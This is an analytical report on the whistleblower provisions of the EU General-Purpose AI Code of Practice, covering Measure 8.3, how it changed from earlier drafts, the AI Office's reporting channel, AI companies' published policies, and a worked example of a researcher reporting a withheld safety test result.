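Measure 8.3 has one binding sentence. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The chairs then list seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture, and three of them directly concern whistleblowing:

- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports
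- the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance on its website
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks

Two other closely related ones are that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and that anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to do so.

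The examples are optional. The chairs joined them with "and/or" and did not introduce them with "including", the word their glossary reserves for lists that set a minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also presented the whistleblower terms as examples of how a company might foster a healthy culture (CSET, 2025).

The examples could still count as evidence. If a signatory dismissed a researcher for contacting the AI Office, the Office could argue that the company was not promoting a healthy risk culture. One of the recitals supports this argument by calling for the chapter to be read in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the company could point to its surveys, channels and published policy, and reply that one dismissal does not prove its culture is unhealthy. The Office could act more easily on a pattern of dismissals.

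The Office can also ask for records. Signatories must keep track of the measures and key decisions in their risk management. The glossary includes all of Commitment 8 in risk management, and Measure 8.3 is part of that commitment. The chapter does not specifically require them to keep a whistleblower policy or count reports.

### How it compares with the third draft

The final example is more detailed than the third draft's brief but binding commitment, and in some ways broader. It covers "any person" with information from work done for the company, including contractors and former employees, where the draft covered "any worker". It also lists forms of retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion, bad evaluations and hostile working conditions. The list includes legal action, which matters to anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

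The example may also cover people who go public, because it refers to a person "publishing or providing information". But "to competent authorities" comes later in the same sentence and could apply to both verbs. People don't normally publish things to an authority, which favours the broader reading. However, the Directive protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, and it would be odd for the chairs to drop those conditions without comment.

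In other ways the example is narrower. The person now needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, as under the Directive. The yearly notice concerns the company's own policy, and the final text omits the AI Office mailbox that was in all three drafts. Like the third draft, the example doesn't cover retaliation for raising a concern internally.

The final text helps clarify whether the code covers models that a company has not released, which was unclear in the third draft. The chairs wrote that companies should manage risks during development, before and after release, and defined "use" of a model to include the company's own use, but they could not extend the AI Act itself.

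People outside the company got firmer terms than its staff, as a comparison of the relevant provisions shows.

| Provision | People concerned | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 8.3, first sentence | Staff responsible for systemic risk | Promotes a healthy risk culture | Binding |
| Measure 8.3, examples | People who work or worked for the company | Runs active internal channels, explains its policy every year, does not retaliate for reports to authorities | Example |
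| Measure 3.5 | Independent outside evaluators | Takes no legal or technical retaliation for testing or publishing | Binding if evaluators follow set rules |
| Measure 9.1 | Users, business customers and other third parties | Tells them about direct channels for reporting serious incidents | Binding where channels exist |
| Appendix 4.4 | Staff | Trains them to recognise and report insider threats | Binding, or an equivalent |
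| Appendix 4.5 | Third parties | Offers a secure channel for reporting security problems | Binding, or an equivalent |

Measure 3.5 shows that the chairs were willing to write a binding ban on retaliation, but employees cannot use it because it protects only evaluators who are financially independent of the company. The only reporting the chapter firmly requires companies to teach their staff is about insider threats, a term defined to include "disgruntled employees". The second draft included security whistleblower policies that might have balanced this, but the final text omits them.

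The chairs do not seem to have published a reason for the change. The drafts had explanatory notes, but the final chapter has none. The change went against public criticism. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the third draft's whistleblower protections were "seemingly stripped back". The chairs may have merged commitments to shorten the text, as they had been doing since the second draft. They may also have wanted to keep the AI Office out of employment disputes. Neither reason explains why they made non-retaliation optional, since they could have moved it into Measure 8.3 as a binding sentence. Making it optional also fits poorly with the principle in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that measures should be specific and hard to circumvent.

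Under a recital, the Code does not affect the Whistleblower Directive or Article 87 of the AI Act, so staff in the EU lost no legal rights when the non-retaliation commitment became an example. Staff outside the EU lost the most from the change.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 signatories of the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Many of the 28 are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the measure would not apply to them.

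Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was not on the list. Neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. These companies must still comply with Article 55 if their models fall under it, but they have made no promise about risk culture.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It has limited staff for this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of its evaluation unit a few days before the powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. These could have covered risk culture, but there is no public sign that the Office has pursued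 any company over whistleblowing.

The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Employees could help with such an inquiry because they may know whether their company's answers are complete.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and board members, can use it and write in any official EU language. They can do so whether or not the provider has signed the Code, so Meta's staff can use it too.

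Reporters can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the case is within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI called it unprecedented for an EU body to adopt the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities.

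The Office accepts a wider range of reports than the law covers. It invites information about any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, even if the reporter cannot name a breach. The Office may consider such a report carefully, but the Directive may not protect the person who made it.

AIWI advised the Office on drafts of the channel's policies and public information, and described its own input as limited. In its list of advocacy work, AIWI says the channel's anonymity, strict confidentiality and dedicated team were "consistent with AIWI's recommendations". The Office may well have chosen these features without AIWI's advice, since the Directive already requires national authorities to have confidential channels and designated staff.

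AIWI welcomed the channel but had reservations besides the gaps in legal protection. It could not check whether the confidentiality rules worked in practice, and it considered the Office's ability to enforce the Act unproven.

There are no published figures on how many people have used the channel. *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission's page about it, gave none in August 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which lists the tool beside a complaint form and a channel for companies that build on others' models, gave none either. No known enforcement case began with an insider's report, though the Office would have good reason not to disclose one that did.

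### Do companies publish their policies?

Employees deciding whether to speak up need to know their company's whistleblowing rules, and outsiders need to see those rules to judge them. A week after the Code came out, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) named OpenAI as the only one of the seven companies it covered to have published its whistleblowing policy. The index's grading sheet, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), recorded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published fragments of theirs.

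AIWI contributed to the index's whistleblowing section, so the two organisations' views are not independent. AIWI also campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The forum post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argued that nobody could assess the policies neutrally unless companies published them.

Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found major gaps in governance, including whistleblowing policies, at the five companies below the top three. By 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy. The other seven companies in the index had not, including three that had signed the safety chapter: Google, xAI and Mistral. Not publishing doesn't put those three in breach, because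 Measure 8.3 mentions publication on a website only as an illustration within one of its examples. No later survey seems to exist, so another company may have published its policy by December 2026.

Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It is unclear how much the Code influenced the policy's publication. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Both Anthropic and OpenAI revised their policies in early 2026, which suggests that the Californian law mattered at least as much as the Code.

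The institute also scored the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawing partly on the Directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google scored close to the two companies that publish their policies because it described its own in a survey for the index. xAI scored 1.0 and Mistral 0.5, but the institute gives no points where it has no information, so a low score can reflect missing information rather than a bad policy. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel.

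Only Anthropic got full marks for letting anonymous reporters and investigators talk to each other, and only OpenAI got them for acknowledging reports within seven days. All nine companies got zero for checking whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation, and zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. The AI Office would find it hard to tell whether staff "actively" use a channel, as Measure 8.3 puts it, if the company keeps no such measurements.

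A company with a good policy can also treat its critics harshly. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The case was not about AI safety, but the institute concluded that such conduct undermined Meta's reasonable score.

### An example: a withheld test result

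Suppose a safety researcher at a signatory finds in a test that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model, and she believes it left the result out of its report to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires that report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so she has good reason to suspect a breach of the Code and probably of Article 55. She tells her manager, who does nothing, then tells the AI Office.

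The Code treats an employee the same way wherever she works. Its example about retaliation does not cover her if the company demotes her before she has gone to an authority, but it does once she contacts the AI Office. She cannot enforce the Code herself in either case.

Telling the manager first also weakens her anonymity. The Office can keep her name secret, but once it asks the company about the missing result, her manager can guess who reported it.

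Her legal rights depend on where she worked and when she acted. If she had worked in Berlin and done all this in March 2026, the Directive would not have explicitly protected either step, unless the company had also broken a law the Directive already covered. Ordinary German employment law generally requires all but the smallest employers to justify a dismissal, but she would not have had the Directive's presumption that the company was retaliating. The Code would have put little extra pressure on the company, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules behind it. It is unclear whether Article 87 would help her if she reported in March and the company punished her after 2 August.

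If she does the same in Berlin now, the Directive fully protects her for reporting to the AI Office, provided German courts apply Article 87 as intended. The company would have to prove that it had good grounds for demoting her, and she could claim compensation. Her conversation with the manager may not be protected, because the Directive covers internal reports made through the company's reporting channel, and a manager may not be part of it. She would be safer using the official channel first, or going straight to the Office.

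In San Francisco, the Directive does not apply, but SB 53 does. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to someone with authority over them. She probably qualifies, because the law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and a biological weapon could easily meet its threshold for harm. An engineer on another team who came across the same result might not qualify.

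Her report to Brussels is less protected. The authorities named in SB 53 are California's attorney general and federal authorities, so a report to the AI Office alone may not qualify for protection. She would have to rely mostly on the Office's confidentiality and the Code's example. She could reduce the risk by giving the same information to the attorney general, preferably before she contacts the Office.
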